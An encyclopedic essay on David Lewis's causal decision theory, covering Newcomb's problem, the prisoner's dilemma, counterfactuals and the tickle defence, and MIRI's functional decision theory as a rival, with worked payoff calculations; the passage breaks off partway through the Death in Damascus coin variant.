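# David Lewis's causal decision theory and its critics in AI alignment

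## Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma

Under causal decision theory, a rational agent should choose the act that she expects to have the best effects. The American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) gave the theory one of its standard forms. He also defended its most disputed recommendation, which concerns Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes of money. Under the theory's main rival, evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that she would be most pleased to learn she had done. The two theories nearly always agree about everyday choices, since an act that is good news is usually good news because of its effects, but they disagree about Newcomb's problem.

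Lewis came to these questions through game theory. He arrived at Harvard as a graduate student in 1962 and wrote his thesis under W. V. Quine, on how a language can rest on convention without anyone having explicitly agreed to it. Between 1962 and 1975 he also worked part-time at the Hudson Institute, a nuclear strategy think tank whose founder, Herman Kahn, promoted game theory as a planning tool. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride, in *An Intellectual Biography of the Young David Lewis*, trace Lewis's interest in game theory to that job, as does his widow, Stephanie Lewis, in her chapter of Loewer and Schaffer's *A Companion to David Lewis* (2015). His thesis became his first book, *Convention* (1969), which treats conventions as solutions to coordination problems. He taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, and then, from around 1970 until his death, at Princeton. After he died, others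 connected his work to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. His main critics in that field worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a rival decision rule in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017).

### The two boxes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts that Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who devised it. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before she chooses, a predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would one-box, or left it empty if he predicted that she would two-box.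 She knows all of this.

| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for one-boxing is a calculation of expected value. A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1, and the expected value of an act is the average of what its possible outcomes are worth, each weighted by a credence. Evidential decision theorists use conditional credences for the weights: how confident the agent is that the box is full, supposing that she takes only that box, and how confident she is that it is full, supposing that she takes both. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the accuracy that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, and with value proportional to money, the sums are:

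- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an evidential decision theorist takes one box, and it isn't close.

The case for two-boxing needs no probabilities. The predictor has already either filled the opaque box or left it empty. If it is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Because two-boxing is $1,000 better in either case, decision theorists say that it dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every possible state of the world.

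Dominance arguments can go wrong, though. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He overlooks that studying affects whether he passes. A dominance argument is safe only where the act makes no difference to the state, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem is largely about what "makes no difference" means. A causal decision theorist means that the act has no causal influence on the state. The argument for two-boxing passes that test, since nothing the agent does now can put money into the box or take it out. It fails an evidential test, as the student's argument does, because the agent's credence that the box is full is 0.99 supposing she takes one box and 0.01 supposing she takes both.

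Two-boxers accept that taking both boxes is evidence that the million is not there. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker raised the puzzle with Lewis in a letter of May 1972, later published as *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980). He wrote that someone who has taken both boxes can rationally bet that they will not get the million, but has no reason to wish they had chosen otherwise, because a different choice would have changed "only the fair betting odds, not the facts". Lewis made the same complaint about evidential decision theory in *Causal decision theory* (Lewis 1988), charging it with "an irrational policy of managing the news", meaning that the agent arranges to receive good news about matters she cannot control.

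Nozick observed that nearly everyone finds the right answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people split almost evenly over what it is. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, with 39.0% choosing both boxes and 31.2% choosing one.

### From a predictor to a fellow prisoner

An obvious objection to Newcomb's problem is that nobody ever meets such a predictor. Lewis replied by finding the same problem in a familiar example from game theory, the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners. Two accomplices sit in separate cells, and each may confess or keep silent. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get heavier sentences if both confess than if both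 keep silent.

Several philosophers had already remarked that the two puzzles were related. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that "related" was too weak and that, as disagreements about rationality, they are one problem. He began by replacing the prison sentences with boxes. You and a partner sit apart from each other. Each of you sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and may take it or leave it. If you leave yours, you get nothing for doing so, but your partner receives $1,000,000. If your partner leaves his, you receive $1,000,000. Taking the thousand corresponds to confessing, or defecting in the usual jargon. (Lewis called it "ratting", because he considered it rational.)

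| | Partner leaves his $1,000 | Partner takes his $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You leave yours | You $1,000,000; partner $1,000,000 | You $0; partner $1,001,000 |
| You take yours | You $1,001,000; partner $0 | You $1,000; partner $1,000 |

This is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Your own payoffs in it are also exactly the four sums in the table for Newcomb's problem, with your partner's choice where the state of the opaque box used to be. Lewis put your situation into three conditions:

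1. You may take a thousand or leave it.
2. You may also get a million, but nothing you do now has any effect on whether you get it.
3. You get the million if and only if your partner leaves his thousand.

Newcomb's problem shares the first two conditions and differs only in the third, under which you get the million if and only if someone predicts that you will leave your thousand. Lewis spends the rest of his argument rewriting that condition until it becomes the one about your partner.

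Lewis first removed the requirement that the prediction come before the choice. The early timing matters only because it guarantees that your choice cannot affect the prediction. Any other guarantee would serve as well, so the predictor could make the prediction while you choose or even afterwards.

Lewis next removed the predictor. Suppose a machine runs some process whose outcome could support a forecast of your choice, and pays out or not according to that outcome. Nobody has to look at the outcome or form any belief about you. Your decision is the same as before, but you now get the million if and only if a *potentially predictive process* has an outcome that would support a forecast that you will leave the thousand.

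Lewis thought the best predictive process is simulation, which means making a replica of you, putting it in a replica of your predicament, and seeing what it does. He allowed the replica to be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a working scale model, or even a pattern of bits in a computer or marks on paper, provided that the pattern corresponds to you in the right way. So in one special case of Newcomb's problem, you get the million if and only if your replica leaves its thousand.

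The most readily available replica of you is another person in the same position, namely your partner. Using him as the replica restores the third condition of the prisoner's dilemma. Each prisoner therefore faces a Newcomb problem in which the other plays the part of the predictor. Because the last two steps narrow the problem to special cases, Lewis showed that prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems but not that every Newcomb problem is a prisoner's dilemma, which he did not need to show.

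### How good the replica has to be

Your partner in a prisoner's dilemma is probably a poor replica of you. If Newcomb's problem required 99% accuracy, the last step of the argument would apply only to identical twins and similar pairs. Lewis answered by calculating how accurate a prediction must be for the two rules to disagree.

Count the million as 1 and the thousand as *r*, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Let *a* be your credence that the process predicts you correctly, supposing that you take the thousand, and let *b* be your credence that it predicts you correctly, supposing that you leave it. If you leave the thousand, you get the million just when the process is right, so on the evidential calculation leaving is worth *b*. If you take it, you get the million only when the process is wrong, and you have the thousand in any case, so taking is worth (1 − *a*) + *r*. Leaving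 comes out ahead when

*b* > 1 − *a* + *r*,

which rearranges to

(*a* + *b*)/2 > (1 + *r*)/2.

Lewis called the left-hand side the average estimated reliability of the process. With prizes of a thousand and a million, *r* is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005, barely above chance. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) gives the same condition in another form. One-boxing has the higher evidential value when your credence that the million is in the box, given that you take one box, exceeds your credence that it is there, given that you take both, by more than 0.001.

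If you expect your partner to match your choice 51% of the time, whichever choice you make, then leaving the thousand is worth $510,000 by the evidential calculation and taking it is worth $491,000. By the causal calculation, taking the thousand is worth $1,000 more than leaving it, whatever the chance of a match. The two rules therefore conflict whenever that chance is above 50.05%.

Lewis used this argument to answer people who dismissed Newcomb's problem because they thought nobody should trust intuitions about "goofball cases" so remote from real decisions. Since the prediction needs so little accuracy, a superhuman forecaster is unnecessary, and someone a bit like you in a similar situation can take its place. Lewis wrote that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

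How often the two rules conflict depends on *r*, which makes the reply weaker than it first looks. The threshold of 0.5005 assumes that the large prize is a thousand times the small one. If the prizes were $2,000 and $1,000, *r* would be 0.5 and the threshold 0.75, which is a lot to expect of a stranger. Lewis granted in a footnote that both rules recommend taking the thousand when the partners are too unlike, when they are likely to choose at random, or when *r* is high. He did not try to estimate how many real dilemmas involve a conflict.

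Other philosophers have disputed the claim that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. In *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, Badici (2023) describes two objections, both based on asymmetries in what the agents know or believe. Howard Sobel accepted in 1985 that many prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems but denied that all of them are. José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2013 that the two problems conflict at a deeper, structural level. Sobel's objection does little to weaken the reply about goofball cases, which requires only that some ordinary dilemmas be Newcomb problems. Bermúdez's objection, if correct, would defeat that reply. Even then, Newcomb problems could not simply be dismissed as fantasy, because philosophers have since collected realistic cases with neither a predictor nor a prisoner. In one such case, a medical condition and an attractive habit share a cause, although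 neither produces the other.

### Defecting against a twin

The equivalence favors neither side. Someone who takes one box because one-boxers probably get their millions has the same reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma by leaving the thousand when her partner thinks as she does, since people who leave it probably have partners who leave it too. Lewis called these views "one opinion in two guises", and he held that the same is true of the views that favor two-boxing and defecting. He ruled out mixing the two positions, for instance by one-boxing against a good predictor and then defecting against an equally good replica.

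Lewis would take the thousand in both problems, however reliable the predictive process and however alike the partners, even if the partners were certain they would decide alike. He reasoned that taking the thousand does not affect whether you get the million, so you end up a thousand better off by taking it. Certainty that your partner will decide as you do changes what you can infer from your choice, but in his view it gives you no more influence over your partner.

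Two perfect twins who both reason like Lewis get $1,000 each, but they would get $1,000,000 each if both left the thousand behind. Leslie (1991) thought that Lewis had failed to accept the force of his own remarks about replicas. He imagined a universe whose other half contains his exact double. If he throws a stone here, his double throws one there, so he can get a bird killed over there by throwing appropriately here. Leslie called this "quasi-causing". He granted that it is not true causation but held that it is just as good for guaranteeing that things get done. Yudkowsky and Soares adopt Lewis's payoffs and cite his equivalence with approval, but they have their agent cooperate with her twin.

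Lewis would have agreed with Leslie that one can safely infer the double's throw from one's own. But he denied that this is a reason to throw, because the double would have thrown, or not, whatever one did. His whole argument against cooperating with a twin depends on this counterfactual, and he had a worked-out theory of counterfactuals to support it.

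## Lewis's case for taking both boxes

Lewis set out his own version of causal decision theory in 1981, in the paper where he accused evidential decision theory of managing the news. He later reprinted the paper, with a postscript, in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*. Counterfactuals come late in the paper. Lewis began his case against the evidential rule with an example that has no predictor or boxes.

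### A small good and a great evil

Someone offers you a small good, which you can take or leave. You may also suffer a great evil, but you are convinced that nothing you do now will affect whether you suffer it. Nothing else important is at stake. Lewis thought it obvious that you should take the small good.

Lewis then supposed that some earlier state, also outside your control, would make you more likely both to take the good and to suffer the evil. Taking the good is now evidence that the state obtains, which is bad news. Lewis denied that this is any reason to decline the good, and wrote that to decline it on these grounds is "to play the ostrich". If the state obtains, you can't remove it by acting as people without it tend to act. Declining the good only shields you from the news, and he stipulated that neither dismay at the news nor the merit of facing it bravely counts as a payoff.

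Evidential decision theory sometimes recommends playing the ostrich, and Lewis worked out when. Let G be the proposition that you take the good and E the proposition that you suffer the evil. The good adds *g* to the value of an outcome, the evil subtracts *e*, and an outcome with neither has value zero. C(E/G) is your credence in the evil, supposing that you take the good. The evidential values are then:

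- Declining: V(not-G) = −*e* × C(E/not-G)
- Taking: V(G) = *g* − *e* × C(E/G)

Declining has the higher value when

C(E/G) − C(E/not-G) > *g*/*e*.

The left-hand side measures how much bad news taking the good would bring. Suppose the good is worth 1 and the evil −100, so that *g*/*e* is 0.01. If your credence in the evil is 0.30 supposing you take the good and 0.28 supposing you decline it, taking is worth −29 and declining is worth −28. Under the evidential rule, you should therefore decline the good, even though declining does nothing to prevent the evil. Lewis held that a theory with this result "stands refuted".

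In Newcomb's problem, the small good is the thousand and the great evil is missing the million, so *g*/*e* is 0.001, the same margin as before. There are also medical examples with no predictor. *Egan and Agents*, which defends evidential decision theory, borrows one from the philosopher Huw Price. In it, doctors discover that a pre-migrainous state causes both migraine and chocolate eating, and that eating chocolate does not cause migraine. A chocolate lover who abstains misses out on the chocolate without making a migraine any less likely.

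Lewis saw the attraction of the evidential rule. You can learn of an act simply by doing it, so the rule is to do the one you would be most pleased to learn of: "You make the news, so make the news you like best." But he objected that seeking good news can get in the way of seeking good results. Gallow points out in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that the evidential rule can rank an act that is better news above one that would leave the world better off.

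The argument is most persuasive in the medical cases. *Egan and Agents* concedes that they allow a more confident verdict than Newcomb's problem does, and that philosophers usually take them to favor the causal theory. A committed one-boxer may still not be persuaded to take both boxes. Lewis acknowledged in his introduction that many philosophers who understood the issues very well disagreed with him.

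### The tickle defence

Some evidential decision theorists replied that their rule never tells you to give up a good just to avoid bad news. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, credits this reply, the "tickle defence", to Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells. Suppose the earlier state makes you likely to eat eggs by giving you a craving for them, the tickle. You can notice the craving before you decide, and once you do, you already have the bad news, so eating the eggs gives you no further evidence. C(E/G) then equals C(E/not-G), so their difference is zero, which cannot exceed *g*/*e*, and the evidential rule lets you eat the eggs.

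Lewis conceded to this defence that a fully rational agent would never face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes complete self-knowledge. But he thought that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Something other than their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, so there may be no tickle to notice. Or they may be unable to tell how strong their beliefs and desires are until they act. Lewis quoted E. M. Forster: "How can I tell what I think till I see what I say?" For such people the act still gives them new evidence, so they can face a Newcomb problem, and a theory general enough to cover them has to be causal.

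Huttegger has since tried to rescue the tickle defence with mathematical models of deliberation, in which an agent repeatedly revises her inclinations as she reflects on them. Other philosophers had used such models against it. Huttegger argues that, on an adequate understanding of rational deliberation, the agent can break the correlation between her act and the state by introspection. She need not fully know her own beliefs and desires at the outset, because she learns them by deliberating. This weakens Lewis's point about people who can't yet tell what they want more than his point about people who are moved to act by something other than their beliefs and desires. If the defence succeeds in Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theorists should take both boxes too, so it doesn't help one-boxers.

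### Dependency hypotheses and the rule for U

Lewis's own rule separates what an agent can influence from what she cannot. A *dependency hypothesis*, written K, is a complete proposition about how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. Exactly one dependency hypothesis is true. She may not know which one, but she cannot change which one is true by acting now, because each hypothesis already specifies what her acts would affect.

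Lewis had suggested that dependency hypotheses would turn out to be the same as certain propositions built from Howard Sobel's version of causal decision theory. In a postscript, he accepted Wlodek Rabinowicz's objection that the two are different. A dependency hypothesis covers only how the things the agent cares about depend on her present acts, while the propositions built from Sobel's theory would cover how everything depends on them. Lewis said the mistake did no damage, because he could have used the fuller kind of hypothesis throughout.

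The agent divides her credence among the dependency hypotheses and evaluates each act A by

U(A) = Σ C(K) V(AK).

For each hypothesis K, V(AK) is the value of doing A if K is true. The agent multiplies that value by her credence in K and adds up the results, and she should choose an act with the highest total. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives a general formula for V from which the evidential value of the same act follows:

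V(A) = Σ C(K/A) V(AK).

The two rules differ only in how they weight each hypothesis. An evidential decision theorist uses the agent's credence in the hypothesis given that she does A, while Lewis used her unconditional credence in it.

In Newcomb's problem only two dependency hypotheses matter. According to one, the million is in the opaque box whatever she does, so she would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. According to the other, the box is empty whatever she does, so she would get nothing or $1,000. Let *p* be her credence that the million is there. Then, with value proportional to money:

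- U(one box) = *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $0 = $1,000,000*p*
- U(both boxes) = *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = $1,000,000*p* + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more for every value of *p*. If the agent grows more confident as she deliberates that she will take both boxes, she also grows more confident that the million is missing. This lowers both totals but leaves the difference between them unchanged.

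The result depends on using the same *p* in both lines. If the first line uses 0.99 and the second 0.01, as conditional credences require with a 99% accurate predictor, the evidential totals of $990,000 and $11,000 return. Lewis would not allow this, because K concerns what is outside the agent's influence. If she raises *p* when she evaluates one-boxing, she credits that act with a full box, although she accepts that the act does nothing to fill it. Conditional credences are the right guide to what she should believe after she has acted. The formula expresses Lewis's position exactly but does not prove it, because a one-boxer can accept all of this and still say that what matters is the probable winnings of people who choose as she does.

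Lewis also set aside agents who are unsure who or where in the world they are. The credences in his theory concern only what the world is like. He observed that doubts about one's own identity or location arise for someone who strangely lacks self-knowledge or who gives credence to worlds in which she has close duplicates. He did not address the decision problems of "such strange agents", but he trusted that his work elsewhere on beliefs about one's own identity would combine with his decision theory without further trouble. An AI system that knows it runs in many copies would be one of these agents.

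### Counterfactuals about a cat

So far the dependency hypotheses have used the idea of causal dependence without explaining it. Lewis explained it with counterfactuals, and his example was a cat called Bruce. Lewis can brush Bruce, stroke him or leave him alone, and Bruce may purr loudly, purr softly or not purr. A dependency hypothesis states what Bruce would do in response to each act. Here are two:

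| If Lewis were to… | Purring depends on what he does | Purring does not depend on what he does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| brush Bruce | Bruce would purr loudly | Bruce would not purr |
| stroke Bruce | Bruce would purr softly | Bruce would not purr |
| leave Bruce alone | Bruce would not purr | Bruce would not purr |

Three acts with three possible responses to each give 27 hypotheses, some of them very unlikely. The bottom row is the same in both columns, so Lewis needs the whole pattern of counterfactuals, not just that one, to tell whether he has any influence over the purring.

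Some counterfactuals don't belong in these patterns. Suppose Lewis is convinced that stroking Bruce has no influence on his purring. He also believes that he would stroke Bruce only if he were in a certain mood, and that this mood makes Bruce purr softly by "emotional telepathy". He could then say, "If I stroked Bruce, he would purr softly", and in one sense he would be right. But he would have reasoned from the stroking back to the mood that caused it, and then forward to the purring, which the mood also caused. Lewis called such statements *backtracking counterfactuals* and excluded them from decisions. He also required that the act and the outcome be entirely distinct occurrences, each capable of causing or being caused.

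Excluding backtracking counterfactuals from the dependency hypotheses matters in Newcomb's problem because Lewis's own formula would favor one box if they were allowed. A one-boxer can say, "If I took only one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the million would be there." The one-boxer is reasoning backward from the choice to whatever the predictor detected in the agent's past, and then forward to the money. Lewis didn't deny that the sentence can be read as true in English, but he denied that, on this reading, it describes anything the choice brings about.

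Lewis knew that the distinction might look circular. If we can pick out the right counterfactuals only by asking which of them describe causal influence, we can't use them to explain what causal influence is. He believed he could pick them out without appealing to causal influence. On his theory, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A holds, and he judged similarity by how well a world matches ours in particular facts and how far it conforms to our laws of nature. He argued that by this standard the most similar worlds usually share our past until about the time of the act, which commits him to a surprising view of choice under determinism. His decision theory, however, requires only that patterns of suitable counterfactuals can express dependency hypotheses, whether or not those counterfactuals also explain causation.

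A successful theory of this kind identifies the counterfactuals that track causation, but a one-boxer can still deny that people should decide by those counterfactuals alone. Lewis relied on cases such as the small good and the great evil to argue that they should.

### One idea in several versions

Others used counterfactuals in this way before Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to a 1972 letter by Stalnaker, which proposed that an agent should weight each outcome by her credence that it *would* come about *if she did* the act, rather than her credence in the outcome given that she does it. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed and publicized the proposal in 1978, distinguishing two kinds of expected value, which they labelled U and V. Lewis's rule and theirs give the same answers if some definite outcome would follow each act.

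Chance is a problem for that assumption. Gallow imagines paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. You would lose either $99 or $100, but perhaps there is no fact about which, because there is no fact about how the coin would have landed. Your credence in each counterfactual is then zero, so every term in the sum is zero, the bet scores zero, and the rule permits you to take it. Lewis avoided this by letting the counterfactuals specify chances, as in "if I took the bet, the chance of heads would be one half". He assumed, "not without misgivings", that patterns of such counterfactuals capture every dependency hypothesis.

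Brian Skyrms preferred to avoid unexplained counterfactuals, so he had the agent distribute her credence over full descriptions of the factors outside her influence. Lewis thought this approach was equivalent to his own if "factors" was taken broadly enough. For example, you may be unsure whether you can influence a lesion in your brain, but you can't influence *whether* you can influence it, so that fact is also a factor outside your influence.

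Howard Sobel's version uses *imaging*, a way of adjusting credences to the supposition that you do a certain act. Conditional credence drops the possible worlds in which you don't do the act and scales up the rest. Imaging instead moves each world's credence to the world, or spreads it over the worlds, that would or might have come about if you had done the act there. When you suppose that you take one box, the credence of a world where the box is full and you take both therefore moves to a world where the box is full and you take one, and your credence in the million stays at *p*.

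Lewis concluded that causal decision theorists share one idea and differ mainly in emphasis and formulation. Armendt agreed that the four theories are very similar in spirit but considered their differences philosophically significant. Gallow says they differ in how each author interprets the counterfactuals and how much each thinks the counterfactuals settle. All four versions favor taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so a one-boxer can't avoid Lewis's conclusion by choosing a different version.

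### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers taunt people who reason like Lewis by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", because one-boxers end up with millions while two-boxers get only thousands. Lewis used the taunt as the title of his other 1981 paper on the subject.

Lewis first gave the paper's best-known reply, that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. The million was not in the box when they chose, because the predictor had reserved it for people it expected to choose irrationally. Gibbard and Harper had already concluded that someone who predicts behavior well and rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, to avoid suggesting that the irrational choice causes the reward.

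Lewis then asked whether one-boxers have to accept this moral too. If a good enough predictor could enrich irrational people whatever rationality turned out to be, both sides would have to agree that wealth is no sign of a rational choice, and the taunt would lose its force. To find out, Lewis imagined that the predictor, who has so far rewarded people who are irrational by the causal rule, changes sides. The predictor announces that he will now leave the million if and only if he predicts that the subject will make the choice that is irrational by the *evidential* rule, whichever choice that is. If neither choice is irrational by that rule, he will never leave the million. He predicts as well as before, and the subject is convinced, or nearly convinced, that he has predicted correctly.

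Lewis proved that this new problem is impossible. Let *x* be the subject's credence that the million is there, supposing she takes one box, and let *y* be her credence that it is there, supposing she takes both. With the usual prizes, one-boxing has the higher evidential value when *x* is greater than *y* + 0.001. That leaves three cases:

| Suppose that… | The evidentially irrational choice is… | Given the announcement… | But then… |
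| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *x* < *y* + 0.001 | taking one box | *x* is about 1 and *y* about 0 | *x* > *y* + 0.001 |
| *x* = *y* + 0.001 | neither | *x* and *y* are both 0 | *x* < *y* + 0.001 |
| *x* > *y* + 0.001 | taking both boxes | *x* is about 0 and *y* about 1 | *x* < *y* + 0.001 |

Each case contradicts the assumption it starts from. The first assumes that one-boxing is irrational, so the predictor pays people whom he expects to one-box. The subject knows this, so one-boxing becomes excellent news, which makes it rational by the evidential rule. The predictor can make a choice rational by that rule if he convincingly promises a large enough reward for it.

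Some people who discussed the proof with Lewis thought the first case had a gap. They imagined a subject who is certain that she will follow the evidential rule. She infers that there is almost certainly no million for her, so she takes both boxes to get the thousand. Her credence that she will take only one box is zero, which leaves *x* undefined, and the contradiction never arises. Lewis answered that someone who is still deliberating can't already be sure what she will do. If she is sure, she no longer has a decision to make, and the distinction between rational and irrational choices no longer applies to her. If she is unsure, she must be uncertain about her credences, about what she values or, most plausibly here, about which standard of rationality she will follow. So she can't be certain from the start that she will follow the evidential rule.

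A predictor can therefore enrich people who are irrational by the evidential standard only if the reward surprises them. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can't claim to be surprised ("We knew what to expect," Lewis wrote), because they understood the predictor's policy and expected to leave with a thousand dollars.

Lewis concluded that the dispute is "a standoff," which people who quote the first reply often leave out. He had hoped to show that both sides must accept the moral, but conceded, with "I regret to say," that the obvious argument for this fails. Two-boxers can consistently hold that the one-boxers' millions prove nothing, and one-boxers can consistently hold that they prove a great deal, because on the one-boxers' conception of rationality nobody can expect, when choosing, that only the irrational choice will bring riches. The reply about reserved riches thus protects two-boxers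 from a charge of inconsistency but gives one-boxers no reason to change their minds.

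## Why Yudkowsky and MIRI rejected Lewis's theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought that two-boxers should be far more troubled than Lewis was by one-boxers leaving with millions. "Rational agents should WIN," he wrote in a 2008 blog post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. He proposed looking first at which agents leave with the most money, and then working out from them what counts as reasonable. Lewis instead started from what an agent can influence, and accepted that a reasonable choice may leave her poor.

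Two-boxers reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky answered that it rewards a choice, paying anyone likely to take one box, whatever their reasoning. In a dialogue in James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), Rachel, who takes the thousand, admits to Irene, who leaves it, that she wishes she were Irene's type. But she says she is wishing for Irene's options and still thinks taking the thousand is right. Irene chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while Rachel chose between nothing and $1,000. Yudkowsky objected that Irene has better options only because of how she chooses. His advice was "Just do the act you envy," because you can copy someone's choice even if you can't copy their genes.

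A causal decision theorist will say that this advice comes too late for Rachel, who would lose her thousand dollars by following it and gain nothing. Yudkowsky conceded that the post was not a decisive criticism. He still needed a decision rule that recommends taking one box without giving absurd answers to other problems.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) offered such a rule, which treats an agent's decision as the output of an abstract computation that may also run elsewhere. A year earlier, Wei Dai had posted a related proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asking readers to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI with access to its own source code. Functional decision theory grew out of both. Soares and Levinstein (2017) argued for it in a conference paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and Levinstein and Soares (2020) published a later version in *The Journal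 of Philosophy*.

### Two calculators

Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048. If you see one display 7336, you can be confident that the other does too. Neither affects the other, and they need not share a design. They agree because they compute the same function, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*.

A shared history isn't necessary either. If humans and aliens discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still give the same answers. But not every correlation counts. A calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo may both happen to be pink, but buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

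Yudkowsky and Soares think that a good predictor is like the second calculator. To predict the agent, the predictor works through an accurate model of her decision procedure, so the prediction and the choice are two outputs of one function. They therefore think it is a mistake to imagine the choice changing while the prediction stays the same. The three theories differ in what an agent varies when she imagines choosing otherwise:

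| Theory | What she supposes | What varies with it | What stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidential | She learns that she has done the act | Everything the act is evidence about | Only what the act is no evidence about |
| Causal | She physically does the act | The act's effects | Everything else, including past predictions |
| Functional | Her decision procedure outputs the act | Her act, her copies' acts, accurate predictions of her, and the effects of all these | Everything else, including mere correlations |

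Soares and Levinstein keep much of Lewis's structure, but their slogan is "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." Their agent still divides her credence among dependency hypotheses. Each hypothesis now states what would happen if her procedure produced a given output, rather than if she took a given action.

In Newcomb's problem, a functional agent calculates the same expected payoffs as an evidential agent, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, but for a different reason. She thinks if her procedure had output "both boxes", an accurate model of it would have done so too, and the opaque box would probably be empty. She doesn't think her choice causes anything in the past. By the same reasoning, she cooperates with her twin in the prisoner's dilemma.

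### Keeping Lewis's complaint about the news

Functional decision theorists agree with Lewis that evidential decision theory leads people to "manage the news", choosing acts for what they indicate rather than what they cause. A standard example is Brian Skyrms's imaginary case of the smoking lesion. A lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer. People without it get the cancer only 1% of the time, and smoking itself does no harm. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000.

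The smoking lesion problem repeats Lewis's choice between a small good and a great evil, so an evidential agent abstains and a causal agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional agent also smokes. The lesion contains no model of her reasoning, so when she imagines her procedure giving a different output, her chance of cancer stays the same.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued that nobody could consistently take one box and also smoke, because the two problems have the same structure. Yudkowsky challenged this in 2010, using chewing gum in place of smoking. In his example, a gene makes people both chew gum and die of throat abscesses, while the gum itself gives some protection. A causal agent who could bind herself in advance would commit to taking one box before the predictor examined her, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would not commit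 to avoiding gum, because that would not change her genes. Yudkowsky concluded that the problems differ even by causal standards. Lewis's followers can accept that the advance commitments differ and still insist that the choices are alike once the boxes are filled.

Yudkowsky and Soares actually recommend that philosophers abandon the smoking lesion. It requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires, and in a population of evidential agents nobody would smoke, so the correlation that frightens them would vanish. They prefer a case that the tickle defence cannot reach. An agent hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumor is true, sends her a letter only if exactly one of these holds:

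- There are no termites, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and she will refuse to pay.

The letter explains all this. An evidential agent who receives it pays, even with perfect self-knowledge, because paying would mean that her house is free of termites. Causal and functional agents both refuse, because paying doesn't remove termites. A functional agent also recognizes that her policy affects when she gets such letters, but changing when they arrive doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

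### An appointment with Death

Soares and Levinstein looked for cases where the causal rule seems wrong even to people who would take both boxes. They started from Gibbard and Harper's story of a man who meets Death in Damascus, flees to Aleppo, and finds Death waiting for him there. In Soares and Levinstein's version, Death has already predicted where the agent will be tomorrow, is never wrong, and must go to the predicted city. The agent values her life at $1,000, and fleeing costs $1.

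Suppose a causal agent is 90% confident that she will stay in Damascus, and so 90% confident that Death will be there. She calculates that staying is worth $100 and fleeing to Aleppo is worth $899. But if she begins to favor fleeing, she has reason to think that Death is in Aleppo, which makes staying look better. Joyce has proposed that she keep revising her credences until the two options look equally good, which happens when she is 50.05% confident of staying. If she then chooses at random with those odds, almost half the time she pays a dollar to flee and dies in Aleppo. An agent who follows functional decision theory expects to die whichever city she chooses, so she stays and keeps her dollar.

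The philosopher Arif Ahmed made the problem sharper by adding a coin. Fleeing is now free, but for $1 the agent can buy a truly random coin and let it choose her city. Death can predict whether she will buy it but not how it will land, so buying it gives her a 50% chance of survival. Let *q* be her credence that Death is in Damascus:

| Option | Value to a causal agent | Value to a functional agent |
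| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay | $1,000 × (1 − *q*) | $0 |
| Flee | $1,000 × *q* | $0 |
| Buy the coin | $499 | $499 |

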